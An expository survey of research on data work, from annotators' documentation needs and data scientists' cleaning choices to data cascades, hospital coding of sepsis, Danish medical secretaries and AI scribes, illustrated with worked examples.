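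Action Data's managers designed three forms: one to agree on a project's scope with the client, one to describe the dataset and one to review problems afterwards. All three dealt mainly with what managers and clients needed, and were in English, which most of the Syrian workers couldn't read.

One of the workshops included three researchers from a Nordic university who had ordered labels for a harbor safety system meant to raise an alarm if, for example, someone fell into the water. The organizers asked them to imagine that they were annotators and write down what they would need to know. The researchers asked about categories, unusual cases and how precise the boxes should be. The real annotators added two questions that the researchers had missed, which were how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people shown in it or the people who had to look at it.

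The annotators at both companies wanted to know who the client was and what the data were for. They also asked for a dated history of changes to the instructions, which would solve the problem with labeling the people sitting on the ground. Action Data's workers wanted to see the rules for rejecting work and a rating of each project's difficulty, but they most stressed the need for clear information about pay. Workers at both companies also wanted a way to send comments to the client. One Syrian worker said that annotators lose the most when communication is lacking, because they have to keep adapting their work.

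This kind of documentation gives annotators some influence over what a label means, as long as clients read the comments and are willing to change the rules. Miceli and colleagues did not test whether the documentation improved the labels. The companies also limited the research. Alamo repeatedly declined to invite a client, and turned down a session for workers without their managers, citing scheduling problems.

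Action Data did allow such a session. The researchers had planned to discuss documentation, but the Syrian workers considered pay more urgent. Managers divided each project's payment equally among the team, regardless of how much each person had done, and the workers had no say in how many people would share it. They wanted to see the pay in writing and be able to negotiate it.

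## How data science workers clean, curate and create data

When labels come back from a contractor, someone in the requester's organization still has to combine them with other data, correct errors and decide what to leave out. This may be a data scientist, an engineer or a manager using a spreadsheet. Michael Muller of IBM and his colleagues proposed the term "data science worker" for anyone who does this work, whatever their job title. Unlike outsourced annotators, these workers can usually change a rule that doesn't suit the data, so two competent people can start with the same table and end up with very different data.

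### Cleaning a small table

Suppose an online store wants to predict how much its customers will spend. Its old sales system wrote dates with slashes, while its new website puts the year first. A data scientist receives these records from both:

| Row | Customer | Age | Joined | Spent last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | 24 | 03/04/2025 | $200 |
| 2 | A. Ruiz | 24 | 2025-04-03 | $200 |
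| 3 | Ben Cole | 36 | 05/02/2025 | $300 |
| 4 | Carla Diaz | | 2025-06-20 | $100 |
| 5 | Dev Rao | 60 | 2025-01-15 | $400 |
| 6 | Eva Lind | 40 | 2025-03-09 | $9,000 |

The first two rows probably describe the same woman. If the data scientist merges them and counts the $200 once, average spending rises from $1,700 to $2,000, because a low spender no longer counts twice. But Ruiz may have spent $200 through each system, in which case the merged row should contain $400. The rows could also describe two different customers called Ruiz.

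The date 03/04/2025 could mean April 3 or March 4. The website's record for Ruiz has April 3, which suggests that the old system put the day first. This is good evidence only if both rows describe the same person, so the decision about the dates depends on the decision about the duplicate. Software may not detect a mistake, since both ambiguous dates are valid in either order.

The order of the day and month can change which customers are in the training set. Suppose the data scientist trains a model on customers who joined by the end of March and tests it on those who joined later. If the day comes first, Cole joined on February 5 and belongs in the training set, while Ruiz joined on April 3 and belongs in the test set. If the month comes first, Cole joined on May 2 and Ruiz on March 4, so Cole belongs in the test set and Ruiz in the training set.

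Data scientists can disagree even more about the missing age and the extreme value. After merging the Ruiz rows, one data scientist doesn't want to invent an age, so she removes Diaz's row. She keeps Lind's because Lind may have been buying for a whole office. Another keeps Diaz's row and enters 40, the average age of the other four customers. He removes Lind's row because one unusual customer would dominate such a small table.

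Both tables now have four customers with an average age of 40, but average spending is $2,475 in the first and $250 in the second. The only 40-year-old in the first table spent $9,000, while the only one in the second spent $100, and her age is a guess. Models trained on these two tables could make very different predictions for a new 40-year-old customer.

Each choice is defensible for some purpose. If the store wants to forecast its total revenue, leaving out a customer who accounts for 90 percent of sales would make no sense. If it wants to know what an ordinary customer spends, Lind's purchases are misleading, though the data scientist could also keep all five customers and report the median, $300. Checking the invoices might show that the $9,000 was a typing error for $900.

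Whoever uses the second table next will see only that Diaz is 40. Muller and Strohmayer use a similar case in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* (2022), in which one worker fills in missing values and the next can't tell which ones were missing. They argue that in ordinary programming, a developer can ignore the details of a function but usually look them up later, while in data science the information is often lost permanently. An extra column marking the guessed ages would prevent this in the store's table.

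Such losses can accumulate. *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, an overview of research by Muller and others, describes data work as a series of steps, each of which tends to make people forget the weaknesses of the earlier ones. A manager who sees the final chart of predicted spending by age can't tell from it that one of the ages was made up.

### Five approaches to data

In a 2019 study, Muller and colleagues interviewed 21 data science professionals and ordered approaches to data by how much the worker intervenes, from least to most: data as given, captured, curated, designed and created. Wang, Weisz and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, summarize these as five ways in which people use their professional judgment to intervene between data and analysis.

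For someone who treats data as given, the main task is to find what is available, as when a data scientist downloads the store's customer table and starts calculating. The call for papers for the *1st CHI 2019 Workshop on Human-Centered Study of Data Science Work Practices*, which Muller helped organize, illustrates several of the approaches with earlier research. It contrasts the view that the environment gives data to an analyst with the view that the analyst actively captures them.

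To capture data, someone has to decide what to measure and how. If the store started recording how long people look at each product, it would have to decide whether to count a page left open overnight. The workshop organizers cite research by Kathleen Pine and Max Liboiron, who pointed out that such decisions shape data before it reaches a computer.

Curation includes cleaning the data, standardizing their descriptions and aligning data from different places. Merging the records from the store's two systems is a simple case. The organizers give the example of transplant surgeons who worked on medical images so that their colleagues could interpret them.

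A worker designs data by making new variables out of existing ones, which data scientists call feature engineering. For example, a customer who spent $200 in two months may be more valuable than one who spent $300 in a year, so the data scientist might divide each customer's spending by their months of membership. The first customer then averages $100 a month and the second $25, which reverses their ranking by total spending.

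Finally, workers create data when what they need doesn't exist. If the store wants to predict which customers are about to leave, an experienced salesperson might read old messages and mark the unhappy ones. These labels serve as ground truth. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), by Muller and others, describes how teams with expert labelers do this. Some settle the labels in advance, some plan to revise them as they go, and some have to improvise. When teams improvised, a client's demands could force them to redefine labels, sometimes after they had labeled everything.

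"Cleaning" is a reasonable word for correcting a date, because a correct date exists and the worker only has to recover it. The word fits the last three approaches less well. A curator has to choose between versions of a table that suit different purposes. A worker who designs a variable has no original column to restore, and there are no labels to clean until the salesperson reads the messages. Rawson and Muñoz, in *Against Cleaning*, remark that the word sounds oddly domestic. It may also make the work seem easier than it is. Thomer, Akmon and colleagues (2022), in *The craft and coordination of data curation*, mention job advertisements for data "janitors", as if anybody could do the work, and for "rock stars", as if it took talent rather than training.

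The five approaches overlap. Entering 40 as Diaz's age is part of curating the table, but it also creates a number that nobody had recorded. Data that one person treats as given may have been created by someone else, as when a data scientist receives finished labels from annotators she never meets. The twenty-one interviews show that people work in all these ways, but they can't show how common each is.

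### Does preparation take 80 percent of the time?

Writers on data science often say that preparing data is 80 percent of the work, but they mean different things by this. Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020), in *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?*, apply the figure to the length of a project. Thomer and colleagues write that preparation can take "up to 80%" of a data scientist's daily work, citing a 2014 paper by the statistician Hadley Wickham. The workshop organizers mention estimates of 80 to 90 percent of the effort in a typical project. The share also depends on whether preparation includes collecting the data, labeling them and designing new variables.

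Zhang and colleagues cite five works for the figure, but at least four are limited as evidence for it. Three are about tools or techniques for preparing data, and people who develop such tools have a reason to emphasize how laborious the task is. A fourth, Muller's interview study, was too small to establish an average for a whole profession. Zhang and colleagues' own survey was much larger, but its questions were about people's collaborators, tools and documentation, not how many hours they spent on each task.

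*The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews by Xin and colleagues with 16 machine learning practitioners, who spent over half their time preparing data and did around 80 percent of the tasks in that stage by hand. The 80 percent figure, which is easy to confuse with the more famous claim, measures how little of the preparation was automated.

Sixteen people are also too few for a reliable average. Judging by these sources, preparation probably took up a large part of many people's time, and more than half in some jobs, but they don't justify a precise figure of 80 percent. All the figures date from before programs could write and run most of the necessary code, so they are weak evidence of how people divide their time now.

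### Data cascades

A poor decision about data can be much harder to correct after a model is in use. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in fields where mistakes can hurt people, such as cancer detection, road safety and lending. The Google researchers interviewed 53 people who built AI systems: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Most were engineers or startup founders.

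"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" defines data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues" that lead to technical debt, the extra work that a team leaves for later when it takes a shortcut now. Of the 53 practitioners interviewed for the paper, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent two or more in a single project.

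One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers objected that the predicted places were wrong, but only after the model was in use. By talking to them, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Following the predictions might have led the patrollers, who were already short of resources, to guard some areas too heavily while poachers moved to others.

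The usual tests were unlikely to reveal this if the test examples came from the same incomplete records as the training examples. Sambasivan and colleagues make a similar point about models that predict poaching. They want to measure how well data represent the world, as well as how well a model fits the data.

The researchers put this case down to a lack of expertise in the subject. They found four main causes of cascades:

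| Cause | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 54.7% | The weather shifts a traffic camera, and the system stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Developers don't realize that most poaching attacks are missing |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Data collectors leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
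| Poor documentation between organizations | 20.8% | A robotics team loses four months of data after collaborators change how the data are organized |

Cascades caused by changes in the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years. Developers often trained models on clean data from controlled conditions, and the models could then mistake a drop of oil or water on a real image for cancer. A few teams made their models more robust by deliberately adding flawed images to the training data, even though this lowered the data's quality by ordinary standards. Good notes also helped. One team studying a rare ocean environment had recorded even the time of a lunch break, which later saved a large part of its dataset.

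Sambasivan and colleagues mainly blame incentives. New models bring publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and rarely rewarded. Their paper's title quotes a practitioner who worked on healthcare in India. Clients expected "magic" and often didn't want to pay for good data. University courses used small, tidy datasets that left graduates unprepared for real ones.

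The people who collected the data often had even less reason to do it carefully. Nurses, farmers and patrollers had to collect data on top of their usual jobs, often without adequate pay. One community health worker in India stopped making an effort because her salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data. Paying for more data did not always solve this, since high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data.

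The 92 percent figure means that 49 of these 53 people described at least one problem under a broad definition, which covers anything from wasted effort to serious harm. It is not the share of AI projects that fail. The researchers found the participants partly through personal contacts, and 74 percent of the participants had collected data from scratch, which gives a team more opportunities for mistakes than reusing a well-tested dataset does.

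The interviews also can't show how much it would help to reward data work better. Incentives probably explain why a developer hurries through data collection, but a well-rewarded team could still fail to notice that the wind had moved a camera. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar projects in organizations that do and don't reward data work.

These findings are in some tension with Muller's. His interviewees shaped their data with considerable skill and thought, whereas those of Sambasivan and colleagues tended to see data as routine "operations". The two groups had different jobs, and many in the second were trying to launch a product. The same person could also enjoy careful data work and still neglect it when a deadline approaches.

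### Pipelines and loops

Textbooks and software companies often draw this work as a pipeline in which people collect, clean and label data, then design features, train a model and deploy it. The poaching case doesn't fit this picture, because the team discovered a problem with the first step only after finishing the last.

Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025), in *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, argue that calling data work a pipeline hides how fragmented and changeable it is, and implies that the people who handle data rank below those who build models. They prefer the image of a network, which they take from Hallam Stevens's research on how biologists turn DNA into data.

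Other studies support the claim that data workers return to earlier steps. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 machine learning practitioners in South Korea or the United States and asked each to lay out the steps for building a dataset. The tasks included recognizing checkboxes in documents, finding defects in mobile phones and detecting hate speech. No two participants followed the same strategy, and they normally repeated earlier steps. They had to weigh cost against consistency, coordinate many kinds of workers, and rely on a feel for the data gained through experience.

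The participants in Cha and colleagues' study also considered manual checking unavoidable, but the study's design may have encouraged this view. The researchers asked them to choose tasks with unstructured data, such as images and speech, because human involvement is more natural there. People who work with tables of bank transactions might have described less manual checking.

Thomer and colleagues found a similar need for judgment at ICPSR, a social science archive with data from more than 16,000 studies. They interviewed its staff and analyzed the tickets in which curators record their work. Curators needed considerable skill and coordination to apply ICPSR's guidelines to particular datasets, even though the archive's detailed guidance and defined levels of curation should have suited it ideally to a fixed sequence of steps. The guidelines set out the intended results but not all the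 work needed to reach them.

Ordinary diagrams also leave out conversations with the people who want the results. Kross and Guo (2021), in *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, interviewed ten data scientists and found six stages in their work with clients. The technical steps in a typical diagram all fall within a single stage, which clients called "magic" because they didn't see or understand it. Before that stage, a data scientist has to win the client's trust and work out what they really want to know. Afterwards, she may have to console a client who dislikes the answer. In the store example, such a conversation would determine whether Lind's $9,000 belongs in the table.

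Going back to an earlier step can cause friction when people have different goals. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of biomedical researchers who worked with data scientists. The biomedical researchers often changed their question after seeing a first result, which is a normal part of science. The data scientists had worked hard to answer the original question and felt that their partners were "wasting our time".

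Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that such collaboration is common. The 183 respondents were IBM engineers, researchers, managers, subject experts and people who communicate results. They described recent projects in six stages, from understanding the problem to talking to clients, and reported working with many others along the way. However, the researchers recruited them through IBM's online discussion channels about data science, whose readers may well collaborate more than other data science workers.

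The pipeline is still useful for planning. A manager budgeting for labeling has to know roughly when it will happen, and a diagram that connects every task to every other would not help much. Even Cha and colleagues condensed about 90 actions their participants described into a pipeline with six steps and 14 tasks. The pipeline does the most harm when a manager takes it literally and leaves no money for collecting more data after the first test. Adding arrows back to earlier steps avoids much of this problem.

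### Automating data preparation

Developers have tried for years to automate these steps. AutoML or AutoAI tools try many ways of preparing data and building models, then rank the results by a measure such as accuracy. Wang and colleagues demonstrated one of these tools to 20 IBM data scientists. Some disliked the idea of automating their craft, while others welcomed help with tedious tasks. Nearly all thought automation was the future of their field, but they expected to work alongside the software rather than lose their jobs to it. The possible savings attracted managers.

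*AutoML in The Wild* (2023) describes the hope that AutoML tools would free people from repetitive work like preprocessing, but also reports frustration and limited use. More recent research has turned to tools that help a person with a single step. For example, *Toward Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge* (2024) examines what makes data workers trust an AI assistant that helps them design features.

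Coding agents can do much more than the tools in these studies, so the limits people described in 2019 are a poor guide to what is possible now. An agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and corrects its own mistakes. Given the store's table, it can find the two Ruiz rows, convert the dates, point out the missing age and question the $9,000. With access to the invoices and the old system's manual, it can look up whether Lind's purchase was real and which part of the date came first.

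Agents also make it easier to try several defensible ways to prepare the data. The store's table involves at least four choices: whether to merge the Ruiz rows, which way to read the dates, whether to remove Diaz or guess her age, and whether to keep Lind. With two options for each, there are 16 possible versions of the data. Few people would prepare all of them by hand, but an agent can do so quickly and show which choices change the result. It can also save the script for each version, which makes it easier to find out later that Diaz's age was a guess, provided someone reads the script or the agent mentions the guess in its report.

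An agent can suggest whether to keep Lind, but the answer depends on whether the store cares about total revenue or ordinary customers, which its managers have to decide. People also have to supply facts nobody has written down. An agent might have noticed that the poaching records were suspiciously sparse in some areas, but the team would still have had to ask the patrollers what was missing.

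## How hospital records are produced and reused

Hospital records have gaps too, and carelessness isn't always the cause. In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his colleagues went through the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles to find out how it chose its patients, but many of the files lacked the information they needed. Garfinkel devoted a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) to the "good organizational reasons" for such "bad" records.

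The reasons were fairly ordinary. Writing something down takes time now, but the record may not be useful for years, and then to somebody else. Staff also knew that others might use the files to judge their work. They wrote for colleagues who already knew the clinic and often the patient. A therapist who reads "came late again" may know what the problem is, but a researcher comparing a thousand patients can't do much with it. The files were a poor source of statistics, though staff could use them to show that the clinic had dealt with a patient properly.

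Hospitals now use the same records to treat patients, send bills, compile statistics and train models. A note that is adequate for the next doctor on duty may be useless for the other purposes, so hospitals employ many people to adapt the records for those uses.

### From a physician's note to a sepsis count

Holten Møller and colleagues (2020), in *Interactions*, describe what happens in a US hospital when a patient develops sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A physician writes about the patient in the chart. A clinical documentation specialist, who reviews charts while patients are still in the hospital, realizes that a coder won't be able to assign a sepsis code from these notes. She sends the physician a question, called a query. The physician rereads her notes and adds a detail in the required format. After the patient leaves, a coder finalizes the codes and enters one for sepsis.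 Elsewhere, a quality analyst and an information systems team search the hospital's database for patients with sepsis, and the analyst prepares slides to explain to the administration why their number has risen.

Holten Møller and colleagues don't give the physician's wording, but she might have written "urosepsis". Many doctors use this word for sepsis that starts in the urinary tract, and a colleague on the next shift would know what to do. But the codes come from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, and under the US rules for using it, "urosepsis" is too vague to code. The coder also isn't allowed to make the diagnosis herself. Even if the chart shows a fever, low blood pressure and bacteria in the blood, she has to wait for a physician to name the disease.

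The query may well correct a real omission and make the record more accurate. But it also adds a recorded case when the patient's condition hasn't changed. If this happens often enough, better documentation alone can produce a rise in recorded cases that looks like an outbreak.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with sepsis every year, and 20 of them die. In the first year, physicians describe 60 of the cases in a way that coders can use, including all 20 deaths. The hospital then hires documentation specialists, and in the second year coders can use the notes on 90 patients, again including the 20 who died. Recorded cases rise by 50 percent, and the recorded death rate falls from 33 percent (20 out of 60) to 22 percent (20 out of 90). A manager who saw only these figures might conclude that sepsis had become much more common and treatment much more effective, even though the hospital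 had the same number of cases and deaths in both years.

Something similar seems to have happened across the United States. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Chanu Rhee and colleagues compared two ways of counting sepsis in 409 hospitals between 2009 and 2014. Sepsis became about 10 percent more common each year according to billing codes, but there was no significant increase when the researchers identified cases from clinical data, such as blood cultures and antibiotic treatment. Queries are only one possible explanation, since doctors also became more aware of sepsis in these years and hospitals had financial reasons to code it. To check whether patients are really getting sicker, an analyst can make the same comparison within one hospital, because a blood culture doesn't depend on which word the physician chose.

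### Orders of reuse

The analyst's chart is at least two steps away from the patient. Bossen and colleagues, in their 2019 introduction to research on data work in healthcare, call such steps "orders" of data. For the sepsis patient, the translations from one order to the next might look like this:

| Form | What it contains | What people add | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical record | Symptoms, test results, treatment and reasoning | A judgment about what is wrong | Whatever nobody noticed or had time to write |
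| Billing data | Codes for diagnoses and procedures | Standard categories that other hospitals share | The physician's doubts and most of the course of the illness |
| Quality measure | The number of sepsis patients and the share who died | A rule for whom to count, and a comparison | The individual patients |

Summaries of hospital records often leave details out on purpose. Nobody could compare 50 hospitals by reading every note, and an insurer doesn't need to know that the physician first suspected a bad reaction to a drug. The omissions become a problem when a question depends on the missing details. From the quality measure alone, the analyst can't tell whether a rise in recorded sepsis comes from more infections or from more queries by documentation specialists. She would have to go back to the charts or ask the specialists when they started sending queries.

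Reuse also changes the original record. The physician in the sepsis case added detail because a coder needed it, and the coder needed it partly because the hospital uses the codes for billing and reporting. Bossen and colleagues point out that each new use creates new dependencies between people who may never meet. If a hospital changes the template for its admission notes, its sepsis figures may change a few months later, and the analyst may not know why.

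Designing a measure can take several professions. In one of the 13 papers that Bossen and colleagues introduce, Bonde, Danholt and Bossen studied clinicians, IT staff and business intelligence staff who developed quality indicators together. The researchers found a good deal of friction and concluded that no single profession could have done this alone. In another of the papers, Wallenburg and Bal describe doctors who adapted, ignored or changed the measures that others used to judge them. Managers will miss this if they treat such a measure as a neutral reading of how well a ward is doing.

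### When a billing code becomes a label

Machine learning can add one more order. Suppose the hospital wants a model to warn nurses when a patient is developing sepsis. It has years of temperatures, blood pressures and test results, but nobody has labeled them. The cheapest solution is to treat every stay with a sepsis code as a positive example and every other stay as a negative one, which makes the coder an unwitting annotator.

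In the first year of the earlier example, 40 of the 100 patients with sepsis had no code. The developers would therefore teach the model that these 40 patients did not have sepsis, although their temperatures and blood pressures were similar to those of the other 60. If the test labels come from the same codes, the model will lose points whenever it correctly recognizes sepsis in one of the 40. As with labels from annotators, this is a problem of validity, and it can arise even if every coder applies the rules perfectly.

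The code also applies to the whole stay, while a warning is useful only before the sepsis becomes obvious. The developers would have to use other data to work out when the sepsis began. They would also have to keep the physician's reply to the query out of the training data, because a model trained on the finished chart can learn to look for the sentence that the physician added for the coder. Such a model would do very well on old charts but be of little use on a ward, where nobody has written that sentence yet.

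Documentation may differ between wards. If specialists review only the charts in intensive care, sepsis will seem rarer elsewhere in the hospital than it is, and a model trained on these records may underestimate the risk to patients there.

People who build models from health data know about some of these problems. For *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022), Google researchers interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, lawyers and machine learning engineers. One said that many datasets were by-products, with descriptions and ICD codes that people had added to understand the patient, not for research. Another asked whether a dataset defined a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, and said that such choices could exclude women and ethnic minorities. A developer might also have to ask the data provider whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the patient's own description.

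Rostamzadeh and colleagues wrote a version of the datasheet questionnaire for health data and tried it on three public datasets, one of them made up of electronic health records. The people they interviewed mostly liked the idea but doubted that anyone would reward them for filling in the questionnaire.

### Coders, documentation specialists and scribes

People in many occupations do this work. *Data work and practices in healthcare* (Bertelsen, Bossen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 papers, found by searching two large databases for papers that mentioned healthcare together with terms such as "data work" or "data practice". The papers covered a wide range of professions and settings but appeared in many journals, and the reviewers thought the field needed more precise definitions. The search could find only papers that used these terms, so it gives little indication of how much research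 exists on the same work under older names, such as coding or record keeping.

In the United States, the switch to ICD-10 in the mid-2010s increased the number of diagnosis codes from 14,000 to 69,000, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help* (2022). Many hospitals then began using the codes to try to improve their payments and their figures for deaths and complications. Hiring of documentation specialists "exploded", and physicians received many more queries.

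*Good organizational reasons for better medical records* (Pine and Bossen, 2020) is an ethnographic study of these specialists that describes their job as translation. They know how clinicians talk about patients and what coders need, and they get clinicians to write usable notes by prompting them about particular cases and teaching them over time. They have to balance getting the hospital paid, improving its quality figures, keeping the record clinically accurate and not wasting clinicians' time.

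A specialist can't review everything, so in practice she mostly looks for details that affect how much the hospital is paid, and the records improve in those places. If a researcher reusing the data finds very detailed records of one disease and vague records of another, the difference may come from payment rules.

The occupation's professional associations replaced "improvement" with "integrity" in its name to emphasize the record as a whole. *Putting the “Integrity” in CDI*, a commentary in the trade publication RACmonitor, argues that most hospitals' programs don't yet deserve the new name. That fits what Pine and Bossen saw. But a hospital that loses money on every sepsis patient because of one missing word also has a legitimate complaint.

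Coders exercise more judgment than their job title suggests. Bossen and colleagues summarize Kathleen Pine's ethnography of hospital clerks and coders who produced the data for measuring the quality of maternity care. Pine calls this work "qualculative" because they have to judge a case before anyone can calculate with it. Suppose a hospital wants to count deliveries that doctors scheduled before 39 full weeks of pregnancy without a medical reason. One page of a chart may put the birth at 38 weeks and six days, based on the mother's last period, while another puts it at 39 weeks and two days, based on an ultrasound scan. Whoever fills in the form has to choose between them, and the choice determines whether the birth can count against the hospital, although the final statistic will not show that there was any doubt.

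Software now helps with some of this work. *Batman and Robin in Healthcare Knowledge Work* (Bossen and Pine, 2023) examines documentation specialists who used a program that scans records and suggests codes, and describes the collaboration as successful. Such a program can search a long chart faster than a person can, but if the physician never wrote down the diagnosis, someone still has to ask her.

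Medical scribes write the record while a physician examines the patient, so the physician can look at the patient instead of the screen. Bossen, Chen and Pine (2019), in *Information Infrastructures in healthcare and emergent data work occupations*, present scribes and documentation specialists as two new occupations that grew out of the move to electronic records. Hospitals had expected these records to save labor, but physicians found that the records took longer to fill in, so hospitals hired scribes to help. A scribe has to decide what belongs in the note. If a patient talks for five minutes about her sister's divorce and mentions in passing that she has stopped taking her pills, the scribe should record that she has stopped taking them.

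### The Danish secretaries

Danish hospitals instead tried to manage with fewer clerical workers. In *The work practice of medical secretaries*, Bertelsen and Nøhr (2005) report that hospital owners expected electronic records to make up to half of the country's medical secretaries redundant. The researchers advised caution because doctors and nurses depended on secretaries for much more than typing.

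Knudsen and Bertelsen write in *Data Work in Health Care* (2021) that Danish hospitals paid for new record systems partly by cutting secretaries' jobs, most recently in 2017 and 2018, when two regions introduced a system made by the US company Epic. The researchers spent eight days following secretaries in four hospital departments and saw why the work was hard to eliminate.

In a heart department, for example, doctors couldn't assess a new patient without an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The patient's own doctor had often made one but not sent it. A secretary then had to write to the doctor's office, follow up by telephone, receive the recording by fax and scan it into the patient's record. Other secretaries received X-ray images on DVDs because two institutions' computers could not exchange them. These tasks hardly appear on an organization chart, but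 the heart patient would have waited longer without them.

*Medical Secretaries' Registration Work in the Data-Driven Healthcare Era* (Knudsen and Bertelsen, 2023) draws on interviews with nine secretaries in six departments, 27 hours of observing them, and conversations with three head secretaries and two people in finance. The secretaries transcribed notes, linked each treatment to the right illness and recorded administrative details such as the reasons for a delay. They also corrected times. The system often recorded a video consultation as lasting hours or even days, because it noted the time automatically while staff entered the codes afterwards.

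Secretaries told Knudsen and Bertelsen that they "fill in the blanks" when a physician's notes are incomplete, for example when the first consultation lacks a diagnosis. They rely on years of experience in one medical field, and the most difficult corrections usually went to people who had been there for ten years or more. This makes the data more complete, but it is harder to say whether it always makes them more accurate, because an experienced guess looks the same in a database as a physician's diagnosis. Secretaries and their managers also said that physicians understand little about registration, though the physicians might have said that the system requires too much.

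### One department after the layoffs

*Digital Omstilling og Sundhedsplatformen* (Bossen and Holten Møller, 2022) gives the most detailed account of what happened after a new system arrived. It is based on 12 interviews and 33 hours of observing secretaries in the neurology department at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen. The department has over 270 employees and nearly 20,000 outpatient visits a year.

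The department began using the Epic system in the middle of 2017. At the same time, the region laid off secretaries, assuming that the software or the physicians would take over much of their work. The system produced long lists of errors to correct. For example, if a nurse recorded a phone call without saying who had called, the record went on a list. At first, managers gave each secretary one or a few lists to work through, and the next morning there was a new list. Secretaries found this monotonous and pointless. Many left, and the errors piled up.

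Things improved after a new head secretary started in early 2020. She assigned secretaries to particular groups of patients and the physicians who treated them, so that each secretary could follow a patient throughout treatment. The department also hired a secretary who was especially good at correcting errors, and the lists were nearly empty within three or four months. Meanwhile, a senior physician the department had sent for training adapted the software, and staff learned which ways of recording data caused errors. By late 2021 the remaining errors came only from day-to-day work, and job satisfaction was high.

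In their later article about the department, *Repair as Empowerment* (2025), Bossen and Holten Møller argue that the secretaries reasserted themselves as skilled data workers against a plan to simplify and automate their jobs. They stress that managers helped the secretaries by appointing technical experts and supporting local changes. They also report that the new system had lowered productivity and given physicians more data work.

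The evidence is good on how the department recovered but weaker on how many secretaries it needed. The department had 22 secretaries in 2017 and 18 in late 2021, when it had hardly any backlog. The prediction that half of them would be superfluous looks badly wrong here, but that doesn't mean every job was necessary. Some of the work had gone to physicians, who cost more. The hospital unit responsible for the new system had suggested the study, and Bossen and Holten Møller couldn't interview the secretaries who had quit. Only about a quarter of the original secretaries remained at the end of 2021, and those who left might have given a less positive account.

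### Patients as data workers

Patients also produce records, increasingly at home. Someone with high blood pressure may measure it every morning and send the readings to a clinic, and a patient recovering from surgery may fill in a weekly pain questionnaire. Fiske and colleagues note that this creates work for families as well.

Five of the papers that Bossen and colleagues introduce deal with patients and the people who treat them. Islind and colleagues studied nurses who discussed data with the patients who had recorded it. A number loses its context when it is moved to the nurse's screen, and the nurse and patient then have to restore that context together. If a patient's pain score jumps from 3 to 7 on a Saturday, the nurse can see the jump, but only the patient knows that she moved a sofa that day. The energy advisors in Bristol had the same difficulty with humidity charts.

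Grisot and colleagues studied nurses who monitored chronically ill patients remotely. The nurses worked less with patients' bodies and more with data, and they had to learn to build relationships with patients they knew largely through readings. Hult and colleagues likewise found that professionals needed new skills when patients recorded and understood more of their own data.

More data from patients may not always be better. Langstrup looked at efforts to standardize the collection of patients' own reports about their health, and asked which data work makes sense and who should do it. A daily questionnaire may help a doctor adjust a patient's medicine. If the answers go only into a national database, the patient does the work for someone else's benefit, though perhaps for a good cause. The people who feel worst may also be the least able to fill in a form every day, so the data could make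 the average patient seem healthier than she is.

### Care, accountability and billing

Clinicians need records because they can't remember every patient and because others take over at the end of a shift. Records also protect patients. Danish hospitals use them to check whether patients get a diagnosis and treatment within the time they are entitled to, and a patient who sues a hospital needs them to find out what the staff did. Recording deaths after surgery in a comparable form makes it much easier to notice if one hospital has twice as many as its neighbors.

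Hospital staff usually have to write records while a patient is waiting. According to ACP Hospitalist, some physicians find queries burdensome, and a query can be too vague or contain too much clinical information. A physician writing in The Hospitalist's *Documentation matters* blames rules that don't help patients, a lack of training, and the need for one record to serve "too many masters", including lawyers, regulators and insurers. The physician doesn't think documentation itself is the real problem.

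Discussions of the ethics of reusing health data have mostly been about privacy and patient consent. *The practical ethics of repurposing health data* (Green, Hillersdal and colleagues, 2022) argues that they should also consider the everyday work of healthcare staff. This seems right, because reuse takes work even when the data already exist. If a new statistic requires one extra minute for each of a department's 20,000 yearly visits, staff spend more than 330 hours a year on it, and the person who asked for it rarely has to find that time.

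Some additions to a chart serve both care and billing. The word "sepsis" can warn the next doctor and help the hospital get paid. Other additions make almost no difference to care, such as a more specific code for a condition that clinicians are already treating correctly. A hospital could ask physicians, for a sample of queries, whether the answer changed anything for the patient.

### Speech recognition and AI scribes

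Hospitals have also tried to save clinicians' time with software. Speech recognition programs turn a physician's dictation into text. AI scribes record the conversation between physician and patient and use a language model to draft the note, which is closer to what a human scribe does.

Speech recognition saved less than one Danish hospital had hoped. *AI was supposed to ease doctors' workload* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes how Silja Vase followed doctors, secretaries and IT staff there for two years. The program made so many mistakes that doctors stopped to correct it more than 40 times per shift on average. Their corrections went to the vendor as training data, so the doctors were also working as annotators. They couldn't see whether this made any difference, and Vase calls it "pseudo-data work". For a year, nobody noticed that one department's corrections were not reaching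 the vendor.

The program also did only part of the job it was meant to replace. When secretaries typed up a doctor's dictation, they scheduled the X-rays and tests mentioned in it. After the change, doctors had to arrange these themselves. Some printed the record and marked it with a special code so that a secretary could do the scheduling.

AI scribes have had somewhat better results. In a randomized trial at UCLA, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or work as usual. Over two months, physicians with Nabla reduced their time writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. Those with DAX Copilot showed no significant difference.

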